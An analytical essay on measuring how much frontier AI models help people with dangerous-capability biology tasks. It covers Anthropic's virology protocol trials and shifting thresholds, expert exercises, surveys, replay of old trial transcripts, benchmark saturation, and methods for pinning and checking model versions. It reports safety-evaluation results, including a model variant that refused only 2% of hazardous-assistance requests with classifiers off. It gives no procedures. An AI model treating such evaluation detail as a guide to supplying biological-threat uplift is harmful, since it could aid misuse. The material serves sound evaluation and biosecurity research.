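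In the trial Anthropic has repeated most often, PhD-level biologists write a laboratory protocol for recreating a hard-to-make virus. They do no laboratory work. One group has Claude and the internet, and the control group has only the internet. Graders score each protocol against a rubric designed by the consultancy Deloitte. They also check for 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably make the procedure fail.

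| Model | Days allowed | Average score with AI | Critical failures with AI (of 18) | Score relative to control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | — | 0.40 | 9.6 | 1.32 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 | 1.82 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.67, later given as 0.61 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 | 1.97 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 | — |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | — | 4.3 | — |

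The three ratios come from the November 2025 Opus 4.5 system card, which compares each AI group with its own control group. The control groups' scores also changed between trials, so the apparently steady rise in the ratios does not reflect the AI groups' scores alone. Dividing each AI group's score by its ratio gives a control score of about 0.31 for the Sonnet 3.7 trial, 0.27 for Opus 4 and 0.34 for Opus 4.5. Anthropic attributes the higher control score in the Opus 4.5 trial to the longer time allowed. If all three control groups had scored 0.31, the ratios would have been 1.32, 1.63 and 2.19.

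The difference matters because Anthropic had stated in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important sign of increasing capability. Opus 4.5 fell just short in a trial with 10 people in the AI group and 11 in the control group, so one or two different recruits could have raised the ratio above 2.

In the Opus 4.6 card of February 2026, Anthropic revised the average score for Opus 4.5 from 0.668 to 0.61, without explaining the change alongside the new figure. If the control score stayed the same, the ratio would fall to 1.80, slightly below the 1.82 for Opus 4. If Anthropic also had the control group's protocols rescored, the ratio could be higher or lower than 1.80. It is therefore unclear whether uplift rose between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, although the number of critical failures fell considerably.

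Protocols written with Opus 4.6 scored lower and contained more critical failures than those written with its predecessor. Anthropic points out that the Opus 4.6 group had three days instead of four. But according to the Mythos Preview card, both groups had 16 hours to complete the task, so the extra day may not have given the earlier group more working time. With ten people in each group, differences between the participants could also explain much of the gap.

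The best comparison in the series is between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In the Mythos Preview card of April 2026, Anthropic compares both with the same control group of six people, and both AI groups had three days. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten with Opus 4.6. Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview protocols as significantly better than the control group's, but only as better "on average" than those written with Opus 4.6. The best protocol from each AI group contained two critical failures. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols alone, with extra tools, and they averaged 4.0 critical failures, so the biologists may have added little to the AI's work on this task.

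The average scores for the Mythos Preview trial are less certain, because Anthropic shows them only in a chart. Secondary accounts give 0.64 for people with the model, but one gives 0.37 for the control group and another gives 0.27, so the ratio could be about 1.7 or about 2.4.

Anthropic also changed its warning threshold during the series. In the Opus 4.5 trial, an average below 4.5 critical failures would have counted as an important signal. In February 2026 Anthropic lowered the threshold to 1.8, arguing that this better represented the obstacles people face when they carry out a complex protocol in the laboratory. Two months later, the average for Mythos Preview was 4.3, which would have met the old threshold but was far above the new one. The argument for the stricter standard is sensible, but a reader who followed only the pass-or-fail verdicts would have missed the improvement.

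Because uplift trials take a long time, the biologists used an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic had also removed the earlier snapshot's safeguards against harmful answers. It considers the two snapshots comparable because they performed similarly on automated tests. That is decent evidence about the model's knowledge, but it doesn't show that biologists would work equally well with both. In the card for Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic writes in one place that all the evaluations used the final snapshot, and in another that human participants generally used an earlier one.

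### Other expert exercises

For the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic also split 20 molecular biologists with PhDs into a group with Claude and a group with only the internet. They had up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological workflows, which several experts graded. The Claude group scored about twice as high as the control group, with no statistically significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. This result is better evidence about those two models than their virology scores, but with so few participants, one model could still have been considerably more helpful than the other.

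The result can also depend on the task. Mythos Preview had clearly helped with the virology protocols, but when ten PhD-level biologists used it to plan hypothetical biological threats, graders judged the results to be consistent with those from earlier models.

The design of the main human exercises in biology changed from June 2026. Anthropic paired biologists with specialists in using language models and gave every team the AI. Because no group worked without AI, Anthropic asked graders to estimate how long the work would have taken without it, or asked participants whether they could have done the work at all.

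| Model and date | Task | Participants | Estimated difficulty without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease | 6 biologists, each with an AI specialist | 40 to 95 working days without AI tools (average 72.5) |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | The same | 5 biologists, each with an AI specialist | 7 of 9 participants called the task impossible |
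| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | One scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, and one about rare earths | 16 in each scenario | 15 working days; 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 called it impossible within 16 hours |

In the June exercise, two of the three teams with general microbiologists outscored all three teams with plant-disease specialists. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' knowledge advantage. In September the specialists were slightly ahead, though the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The task and format were the same, but with only six teams in June and five in September, chance could easily explain the change in order.

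Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the November results from Anthropic's system card. The drop from 72.5 working days for Mythos 5 to 15 for Mythos 5.2 doesn't show that uplift fell by four fifths, because the tasks and baselines were different. In June the graders estimated how long the work would take without AI tools, and in November how long it would take without Mythos 5.2. If they assumed in November that people would use an older model, that estimate would be much shorter.

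The card's own comparison is more informative. Graders estimated that submissions written with Opus 5.5 would take 8.4 working days to reproduce, compared with 15 for those written with Mythos 5.2. A model that writes longer reports could increase this estimate without making the plans any better. None of the reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Such estimates can be very unreliable. Outside experts predicted a time saving of almost 40% in METR's first trial, but the trial found a 19% slowdown, an error of nearly 60 percentage points. Graders who can examine the finished work have more information than those experts did, and the difference they estimate is much larger. Taking 16 hours instead of 15 working days saves almost 90% of the time, so an error as large as the experts' would still leave some saving.

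The missing control group may be another effect of rising AI use. If most participants consider a task impossible without the model, few will want to try it unaided, and those who do may produce nothing worth grading. A control group would also no longer show what people could do before AI. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic says it measures uplift relative to what people could achieve with 2023 tools. But internet searches in 2026 returned AI summaries, which Hong and colleagues had to block in their laboratory trial.

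According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, most of Anthropic's decision about chemical and biological risk depends on how the model performs in human-run tests. Because these exercises are small, a few unusually able or unlucky participants could influence a company's judgment about whether a new model is more dangerous than the last.

### What technical workers report

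Surveys avoid the need for a control group by asking people to estimate how their work would have gone without AI. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students, how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median estimates were that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and would make it 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027.

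METR collected all of these figures between February and April 2026, so the 2025 figure relies on memory and the 2027 figure is a forecast.

METR's first trial was under way in March 2025, so it offers a rough check on the survey respondents' memory. Work that goes 1.3 times as fast takes 23% less time, which is close to the 20% saving that developers in the trial believed they had made and far from the 19% slowdown that METR measured. The comparison is loose because the survey respondents were different people and estimated value instead of speed. Still, it suggests that people asked a year later may report what they believed at the time, including their mistakes.

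When METR asked about speed in 2026, the median answer was three times as fast. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure, because AI encourages people to do things that were not worth the effort before. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even if the dashboard doesn't matter much to the project. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's working-day estimates, since a report that would take 15 days to reproduce may not be worth 15 days of a biologist's time.

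METR warns that the survey answers may be too high. The developers in its first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points on average. In the survey, METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of its questions about value. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. The sample is also unlikely to be representative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

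The trend would be accurate if people exaggerated by the same factor every year, but that factor could easily change. Someone who last worked without AI two years ago has only a distant memory to compare with, and AI may since have changed which tasks they choose to do. METR hopes to question the same people again, which would let it compare their forecasts for 2027 with what they report that year. That would test whether their beliefs are consistent, but finding out whether they are true would still require a trial or some other measurement of their work.

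## Replaying old questions on new models, and benchmark trends

Replay is a cheap way to check whether an old trial's results still apply to current models. Researchers give a newer model the questions that participants asked an older one, and score its answers. The 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, while replaying it requires only the stored conversations, access to a newer model and people who can grade the answers.

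Replaying old questions works best where a participant faced a decision that graders can mark as right or wrong. The researchers send the newer model everything the participant had typed or uploaded before that decision, and repeat this several times because a model's answers vary between runs. Ideally, they also rerun the old model. If its new answers score differently from the stored ones, the settings or the grading must differ from the original study, which makes the comparison with the newer model suspect too.

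A replay can also fail because the old questions give a better model no way to score higher. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) examines diary-like entries that a language model wrote in mid-2025 about a real person's life, many of them describing scenes that never happened. In the replay, two 2026 models received the archived prompt and template, plus a single quotation for each of 60 days. Both models' entries failed fact-checking on every day, no better than the originals. But one quotation doesn't contain the events of a day, so any model that agreed to write the entry would have had to make them up. The original entries also came from ten days of conversation with a person, whereas each replayed entry came from a single request.

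### The 2025 laboratory trial, reanalysed

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a collaboration between SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the trial by Hong and colleagues. They focused on a planning step in the molecular cloning task, where participants had to pick the right materials from a set the trial team supplied, and then a suitable method for combining them. People can do all of this at a computer, so a language model ought to help.

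In the original coding, 56 of the 77 people in the AI arm got past this step, but only 12 went on to make the correct product. Many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right, so some of the other 44 may have used the wrong material, although they appeared to have failed at the bench for lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded the step according to what each person used in their last attempt.

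| People in the AI arm | Original coding | Recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a method that would work | — | 29 |
| Made the correct product | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the bench | 21% | 41% |

Only 29 people could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) did. Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate for the hands-on part could be "as high as" 41%, because nobody can know whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway. Another reason to treat 41% as an upper limit is that the recoding uses the last attempt, so someone who chose correctly, spoiled the experiment through poor technique and then tried different materials would count as having failed at planning.

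These counts cover only the AI arm. In the control arm, 14 of 76 people succeeded at cloning without AI, so they evidently got through the planning step. Recoding the control arm's notebooks in the same way would show whether the models led people to worse choices than a web search did, or whether the step was just hard for novices.

The transcripts show that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that the advice became more accurate over that period. The older models also performed much worse on poorly written prompts. This matters a great deal for novices, who may not know which details a model needs, but probably less for trained biologists, who are more likely to supply them unasked.

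Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future studies with more advanced models could find greater uplift. This remains uncertain because no participant read the 2026 models' better advice, challenged it or used it in the lab.

### From better advice to greater uplift

The recoded figures give a rough estimate of how much better advice might have helped. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 ended up with the wrong materials or the wrong method. If a 2026 model had corrected all 31 people's choices, and they had then done as well at the bench as the other 29, about 25 people in the AI arm would have succeeded, or 32%, compared with 18% in the control arm.

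But people who chose badly may also have been less careful or less able at the bench. If the 31 had succeeded half as often as the others, the AI arm's rate would have been 24%. If they had succeeded a quarter as often, it would have been 20%, hardly better than the control arm. So the same improvement in advice could produce a large uplift on this task or almost none.

All three figures assume that the participants would have asked for the advice and followed it, but some might not have. People in the AI arm trusted AI less as the trial went on, and someone who has already had two bad answers may well disregard a good one. Trained people may not make full use of a model either. In Anthropic's virology trial, Mythos Preview did about as well working alone with extra tools as it did with biologists.

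Conversations are also harder to replay than single questions. If researchers leave the old model's replies in the transcript, the newer model has to build on the old model's mistakes. If they remove the replies, the participant's next message may refer to advice that is no longer there. They could have another AI play the participant, but the result would then depend on how well that AI imitates a confused participant. A replay can also understate a newer model's usefulness because the participant can't respond to it. The new model might ask for a missing file where the old one guessed, and the transcript can't show whether the participant would have sent it. In its post about the trial, METR asks how novices can learn to get the most out of new models. A replay can't help answer that because it reuses their old prompts.

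Safeguards also complicate a replay. The trial's models had no classifiers, but an ordinary 2026 subscription does, and those classifiers might intervene on many of the replayed questions. The replay would then be a poor measure of how much the models have improved, though it would still fairly show what the public can get.

Even a real gain in cloning might not show up in the trial's main result. Active Site, which ran the trial, says the chance of completing all three core tasks is the product of the chances of completing each one. Doubling the success rate in cloning would therefore roughly double the overall rate, from 5% to 10%, if nothing else changed. In a second trial of the same size, eight people might finish with AI and five without. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about −5 to +13 percentage points, so the main result would again be no significant difference.

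People are using the 2025 result to think about present risks. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's estimates. They also predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. The replay gives them a reason to be less confident in the first set of forecasts, but it doesn't show whether a repeat would find fivefold uplift or none.

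### What saturation does to a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers give to one model after another. The dated scores can show how much model performance has changed since a trial ended, and collecting them requires no participants. But the tasks stop being informative once most models can do them.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report, study this with item response theory, a method that also underlies many school and university admissions tests. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. In a common version, the probability that a model completes a task is

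P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The information a task gives about a model's ability is a²P(1 − P). This is greatest when the model has an even chance of success. At a 99% chance it falls to about 4% of that maximum, so it would take some 25 such tasks to tell researchers as much as one well-matched task.

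Ellison and colleagues find that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but that some difficult ones still separate newer models from older ones. Recent gains are concentrated in these difficult tasks, which an overall score can hide. Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy tasks that every model completes and 20 hard ones, and a new model raises the number of hard tasks completed from 5 to 15. The overall score rises only from 85% to 95%, although success on the hard tasks has tripled. The RAND report describes the difficult tasks as theorised to be relevant to real-world risk. That is a judgment about what the tasks involve, and nobody has observed people doing more in a laboratory with the newer models.

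When a benchmark saturates, its makers usually write a harder one. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) is a harder version of LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology research tasks, written after models came close to perfect scores or passed human scores on parts of the original. It has more than 1,900 tasks, asks for written answers instead of multiple choice, and often requires a model to find the right paper or read a file. The same models scored between 26 and 46 percentage points lower than on the old version, so joining the two sets of scores into one trend would make AI appear to have become much worse at biology in 2026. Researchers can make the scores comparable by running older models on the new benchmark, but only while those models are still available. Companies may already have retired the models used in a trial that ended a year ago.

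Saturation can also mean that models have overtaken people. Epoch AI, a research organisation, writes that publicly described benchmarks for biological risk have all saturated rapidly, including some built to capture practical laboratory skills, and that it is hard to be certain what this implies for the risk. On the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the tests still in use, OpenAI's latest flagship model scores about 61%, against 21.6% for experts, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Scores can still rise well above 61%, so the test is still useful for comparing models. It is much less useful for predicting what a virologist would gain from using the model, because the model was already far ahead of the experts before its latest improvement.

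### Recent signals from biology

The biology scores don't rise evenly with every release. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four knowledge benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test and slightly higher on a test about human pathogens, but lower on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no step change. A study that swapped GPT-6 Astra for GPT-6.2 Astra halfway through could reasonably expect little difference in what the model knows about biology.

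SecureBio leaves refused questions out of these scores, and points out that they therefore don't describe the help available to users under normal safeguards. In its tests, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with the outer classifiers switched off refused only 2% of requests on one test of hazardous assistance. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The four variants in SecureBio's chart of virology scores all scored between about 59% and 62%. Ordinary users would have noticed no difference, because the classifiers blocked all of those requests throughout. But researchers who run a trial with the classifiers off, as Hong and colleagues did, could see refusals go from rare to universal while the benchmark score barely changed.

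OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, a benchmark that is closer to biologists' daily work. Published on 6 November 2026, it consists of 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that older benchmarks rely on images chosen for scientific papers, and so may miss the ambiguity of real results. It built the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, according to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report. The data include photographs of culture plates, microscope images and instrument readings.

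OpenAI uses the benchmark to compare GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports both improvements and remaining weaknesses. This is the right kind of comparison for a study of trained biologists that began with one of these models and ended with the other. With only 100 tasks, though, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points as an estimate of performance on similar tasks. Comparing the models task by task narrows the uncertainty about the difference between them. A large gain on the benchmark may also be no help to biologists if the model has become competent at something they already do well in ten seconds, such as reading their own plates.

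### The pace of general progress

Because individual benchmarks are replaced over time, Epoch AI also combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, the best score rises about 7 points during a six-month study, more than the 4 points separating the highest and lowest of these three models. It would have risen about 17 points between the end of the 2025 laboratory trial and the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues.

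These figures are good evidence that a result from mid-2025 concerns models well behind the current ones, but weaker evidence of how far behind it is for any particular kind of work. Lee also breaks the index down by field, and the models rank differently in different fields. GPT-6 Astra sets a record of 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering is below Fable 5.1's 167. Biology results can also differ from the general index. By November, Epoch AI had Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it, about five points above GPT-6 Astra. Five points is four months of progress at the usual rate, yet GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on some parts of SecureBio's biology tests and lower on others.

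The scores themselves can change between editions. Epoch AI's November figure for GPT-6 Astra was 169, three points higher than the one Lee gives, presumably because new benchmark results had come in. A research team citing the index should therefore take all its scores from the same edition.

### High scores and the null result

The 2025 trial is an unusually direct test of whether models' benchmark gains help the people who use them, because one part of LAB-Bench covers the same kind of work as one of the trial's tasks. In that part, models plan molecular cloning in realistic scenarios. Laurent and colleagues cite reports from 2025 that models had passed human level on it, but warn that the human comparison has weaknesses. That same summer, the trial's novices did no better at cloning with AI than without it.

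The reanalysis explains some of this. A benchmark question contains everything needed to answer it, in a sensible order, and the score measures what a model does with that information. The novices had to work out for themselves what to ask and what to attach, and the mid-2025 models were bad at compensating for what the novices left out. The novices then had to carry out the plan by hand, which the benchmark doesn't test. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is mostly about the gap between measurements like these and an estimate of real-world risk, and the cloning task shows that the gap can be large even when the subject matter is nearly the same.

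Trained biologists would lose less along the way, but they also have less to gain from advice on a step they could plan unaided. It is unknown which difference matters more, though some evidence suggests that help with thinking doesn't automatically speed up experiments. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

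Benchmark trends can also understate growth in uplift. A flat score on a saturated benchmark isn't evidence that uplift has stopped rising, and people may keep finding better ways to use a model whose scores don't change.

To convert benchmark scores into uplift, researchers would need several trials, each with a different model but the same task, kind of participants and control condition. They could then plot uplift against score and see whether the points fell near a line. Anthropic's virology series comes closest, but its trials changed as well as Claude, so a line through its points would reflect both changes.

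## Fixing, logging and checking the version

Trials would be easier to compare if the AI stayed the same within each one. Researchers can try to do this by pinning the model, which means using one named snapshot for the whole study instead of an alias. Pinning doesn't fix everything that shapes the answers, so a study also needs a record of what each participant used and a way to detect unannounced changes.

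### How to pin a model

1. Choose a snapshot, and check the documentation to make sure its name isn't an alias. All nine AI companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer versioned names through their APIs. Only five document a name that users can pin, and only two publish a list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to.
2. Confirm that the model's retirement date falls after the last participant's last session, with some time to spare for rerunning questions. If a company commits to keeping a model for a year after release, a nine-month study has to start within three months of the release.
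3. Build an interface for the study, such as a web page that sends each message to the API with the snapshot's name attached. Participants then have no menu from which to pick another model. The page needs the features they would normally rely on. According to METR, 40% of participants in the 2025 laboratory trial never uploaded an image, so a text-only page would have taken something away from the other 60%.
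4. Freeze the system prompt, the tools and the settings, including how long the model reasons and how long its answers can be. Keep them in one numbered file, and give the file a new number after any edit. Nobody can freeze the results of a web search, but both arms search the same web.
5. Decide whether a question that a safeguard blocks should go to another model or return nothing, and keep to that choice. Then save the model's answers to a set of test prompts before the first participant starts.

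The choice of host is also part of the treatment. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September, so a study could gain almost five months by using Bedrock from the start. Switching hosts halfway is riskier because hosts can add their own filters. For example, Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure applies content filtering to GPT-5 models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not.

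### What pinning misses

A snapshot name fixes the weights, but not the safeguards or the machines that run the model. Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 and its new biology classifier in August 2026 both changed what people got from a model whose name stayed the same. None of the nine companies ties its content policy to a particular snapshot, so a stricter policy can affect a study that uses a pinned snapshot as soon as the company adopts it. They also give outsiders no way to confirm that the system behind a name is the one the company evaluated, and the version name returned with an answer is only the company's own report.

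Researchers can avoid most of these problems by running an open-weight model on their own computers. They then control the weights, the software and any filters, and no company can retire the model. This suits a general question, such as whether better planning advice leads to more successful experiments, much better than a study of a particular hosted product.

Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company is not as safe. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024) checked 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from Meta's published weights. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a content hash, a code computed from the files that changes if the files change. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other company in their sample.

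For a hosted model with strict biology safeguards, an agreement with the company is better than either option. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed that companies guarantee fixed versions for a study's duration, give version numbers to whole configurations as well as models, and offer snapshots through secure research environments. An agreement could also cover the classifier and the model that answers blocked questions, and require the company to report serving faults promptly. But it makes the researchers dependent on the company. One interviewee said a contract can protect the right to publish, but Paskov and colleagues add that researchers may lack the bargaining power to get such terms.

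The main drawback of pinning is that the model becomes outdated. If a study had pinned Fable 5 when access returned on 1 July 2026 and run until the end of November, it would have finished two releases behind. Experts might have abandoned the model by then, and participants who knew about the newer ones might have used them secretly at home. Government teams face the same choice. *i.AI's approach to evaluation*, from the UK government's AI incubator, discusses evaluating a "frozen snapshot" of a tool and merging it with the live version later, running a smaller evaluation, or waiting until the product is more stable. Waiting makes sense for a team that controls its own product, but researchers may never start if they wait for frontier models to stabilise.

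### Four designs

Whether an outdated model is a problem depends on what the study is for. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often conflate how well participants use AI for a task now with how well they would use it a few years after a launch, once they had improved. Researchers should decide which of these the study is meant to measure before they choose how to handle versions.

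| Design | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One pinned model | How much does this model help? | Experts may have moved on before the results appear |
| Whatever is current | How much did access to AI help during these months? | The result belongs to no single model |
| A pinned arm beside a current arm | How much did the updates add? | It takes far more participants |
| Continuous recruitment | How does uplift change from model to model? | Each model gets few participants |

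A study of whichever models are current is the easiest to run, since participants can use ordinary subscriptions. The 2025 laboratory trial was close to this design, because it defined the treatment by company and added new models as they came out.

A trial can separate the effect of model updates from the effect of practice, which a before-and-after comparison can't do, by running a pinned arm and a current arm alongside a third arm without AI. Both AI arms practise for the same number of weeks, so the difference between them estimates what the updates added. Suppose that 50% of people finish a task with the pinned model and 60% with the current one. A trial would need about 385 people in each AI arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 80 in each, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −5 to +25 percentage points. Both AI arms use the same model until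 the first update, so data from before then add nothing to the comparison.

A less resource-intensive variant is to randomise the date of the update. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, suggests randomising when people get access to an AI system. Researchers could do the same with a new version by moving half the participants to it in week 10 and the rest in week 14. This gives four weeks of randomised comparison, and everyone gets the newer model in the end. Four weeks may be enough for short computer tasks, but not for an experiment that takes two months.

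In a post for METR, Luca Righetti proposes usually running trials perhaps twice a year, with benchmarks covering the releases in between. If decision-makers needed constant evidence for a period, he imagines a "continuous" trial that recruits new participants and observes them as new models come out. The nearest equivalent in medicine is a platform trial, which adds and drops treatments under one standing protocol. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, already has a protocol of this kind for AI. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) sets out an adaptive platform study of tools that help produce such reviews.

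Experts are hard to recruit in large numbers. If a study recruits 20 biologists a month and a new model arrives every two months, 20 people use each model and 20 serve as controls. With success rates around 50%, the 95% confidence interval for each model's effect would extend about 31 percentage points either side of the estimate. The study could reveal a trend over two years, but it could hardly show whether one release was better than the last.

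### The version log

Whichever design they choose, researchers need a dated record of what each participant used. Under the UK guidance, evaluators should specify which AI model they used and how. For a study lasting months, a sentence in the methods section isn't enough. The study's software should log one line for every answer. The table shows a sample line for the fictional Helix.

| Field | Sample entry | Purpose |
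|---|---|---|
| Participant | P-047, treatment arm | To link the answer to a person's results |
| Timestamp | 2027-03-16 10:22:31 UTC | To match the answer with company notices |
| Model requested | `helix-2-2027-01-15` | To check that the software kept to the protocol |
| Model identifier returned | `helix-mini-2026-10-02` | To find out which model answered |
| Interface | Study web page, through the API | To separate the API from the chat application |
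| Settings | Medium reasoning; web search on; system prompt version 3 | To detect changes made by the study team |
| Safeguard block or fallback | Fallback, biology classifier | To measure how often safeguards intervened |
| Client version | Study page 1.4.2 | To trace faults in the study's own software |

Here the software requested Helix 2, but a safeguard sent the question to a smaller model. A team that recorded only the requested model's name, as Facchini did in 2025, would wrongly attribute the answer to Helix 2. Timestamps should give the calendar date, not a count such as "day 28", which can mean the 28th day or the 28th session.

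In a chat application, software can't fill most of these fields. Researchers can ask participants to note the displayed model name and app version at the start of each session, and to take a screenshot whenever the app shows a notice that another model has answered. They should write "unknown" for the snapshot instead of inferring it from a release date, because companies often release a model to different users on different days. If control participants may use AI, they need a log too, even if only a weekly question about which products they used.

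Researchers can replay the prompts later if they save them, along with the answers, in a separate, more secure file. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also valued detailed interaction records because researchers can use them to check what treatment each person actually received.

### Daily test prompts

A log records only the changes that the company reports. To catch others, researchers can send the same prompts every day, using the participants' interface and settings, and compare the answers with those they saved at the start.

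The set should include harmless research questions from the participants' own field, some of them close to what the safeguards block. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for this purpose:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

where g(x) is the type of outcome for prompt x, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral elsewhere, and t and t+1 are consecutive versions. If 6 out of 40 questions that used to get an answer now go to a weaker model, D is 15%. The statistic can't detect a worse answer, only a different type of outcome, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness as well. Researchers should also run the set twice on the first day to see how often outcomes differ by chance.

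A team can use model equality testing, which Gao and colleagues applied to the Llama endpoints, to check whether the model itself has changed.

1. Before the study, send 25 prompts ten times each and save the 250 answers, cut off at 50 tokens.
2. On the day of the check, do the same again.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which their characters match. Work out the average for pairs of old answers, for pairs of new answers and for mixed pairs.
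4. Calculate (old–old average) + (new–new average) − 2 × (old–new average). If nothing has changed, the result should be close to zero.
5. Shuffle the old and new labels many times and recalculate. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result as large as the real one, conclude that something changed.

By design, the test gives a false alarm in about 5% of checks. In simulations that compared tokens, it detected changes such as compressed weights or hidden watermarks with a median power of 77.4%. It is weaker when it compares characters, which are often all that an API returns. It almost always detected a switch to an unrelated model, but only 75% of switches between a small and a large Llama 3.1 model. A check of the most expensive endpoint cost less than a dollar.

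*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports worse results, with power below 20% for detecting compressed versions of smaller models. Power was usually near 5%, which is no better than chance. The study also found large differences between copies of the same model running on different software, which could cause false alarms if a company changed its servers but not the model's weights.

If the API returns token probabilities, the method that Chauvin and colleagues used for their hourly monitoring is far cheaper, at $0.14 a year instead of $146. They average the log-probability of each possible first token over ten one-letter requests, then use the same shuffling procedure to compare the averages with earlier ones. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. On a set of mostly small changes, their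 test had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing and 0.5 for guessing.

The later, text-only method by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues uses prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words, so even a slight change to the model shifts which word comes first. With five such prompts and three answers to each, the method reached an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. They found at least one suitable prompt for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Tests this sensitive also detect trivial changes, so researchers should investigate an alert before changing the analysis.

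*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that covers more recent models. The test involves asking a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. With five such questions and 50 answers to each, it was right more than 99.5% of the time for four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. This figure slightly overstates the test's reliability because it gives little weight to false alarms. Fifteen of every sixteen comparisons involved a different model, so even if the test wrongly flagged the correct model 5% of the time, accuracy would fall by only 0.3 percentage points. Each check cost between $0.003 and $0.048, after a one-off cost of up to $0.96 for reference answers.

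Miao and colleagues can also estimate what share of requests goes to a known fallback model. If the pinned model picks "7" 60% of the time, the fallback picks it 20% of the time, and the service now picks it 50% of the time, about a quarter of the answers come from the fallback. This assumes the share is the same for every kind of request. A biology classifier would never block a request to pick a number, so the estimate could be zero even if every virology question went to the fallback. So the daily set needs questions from the participants' field.

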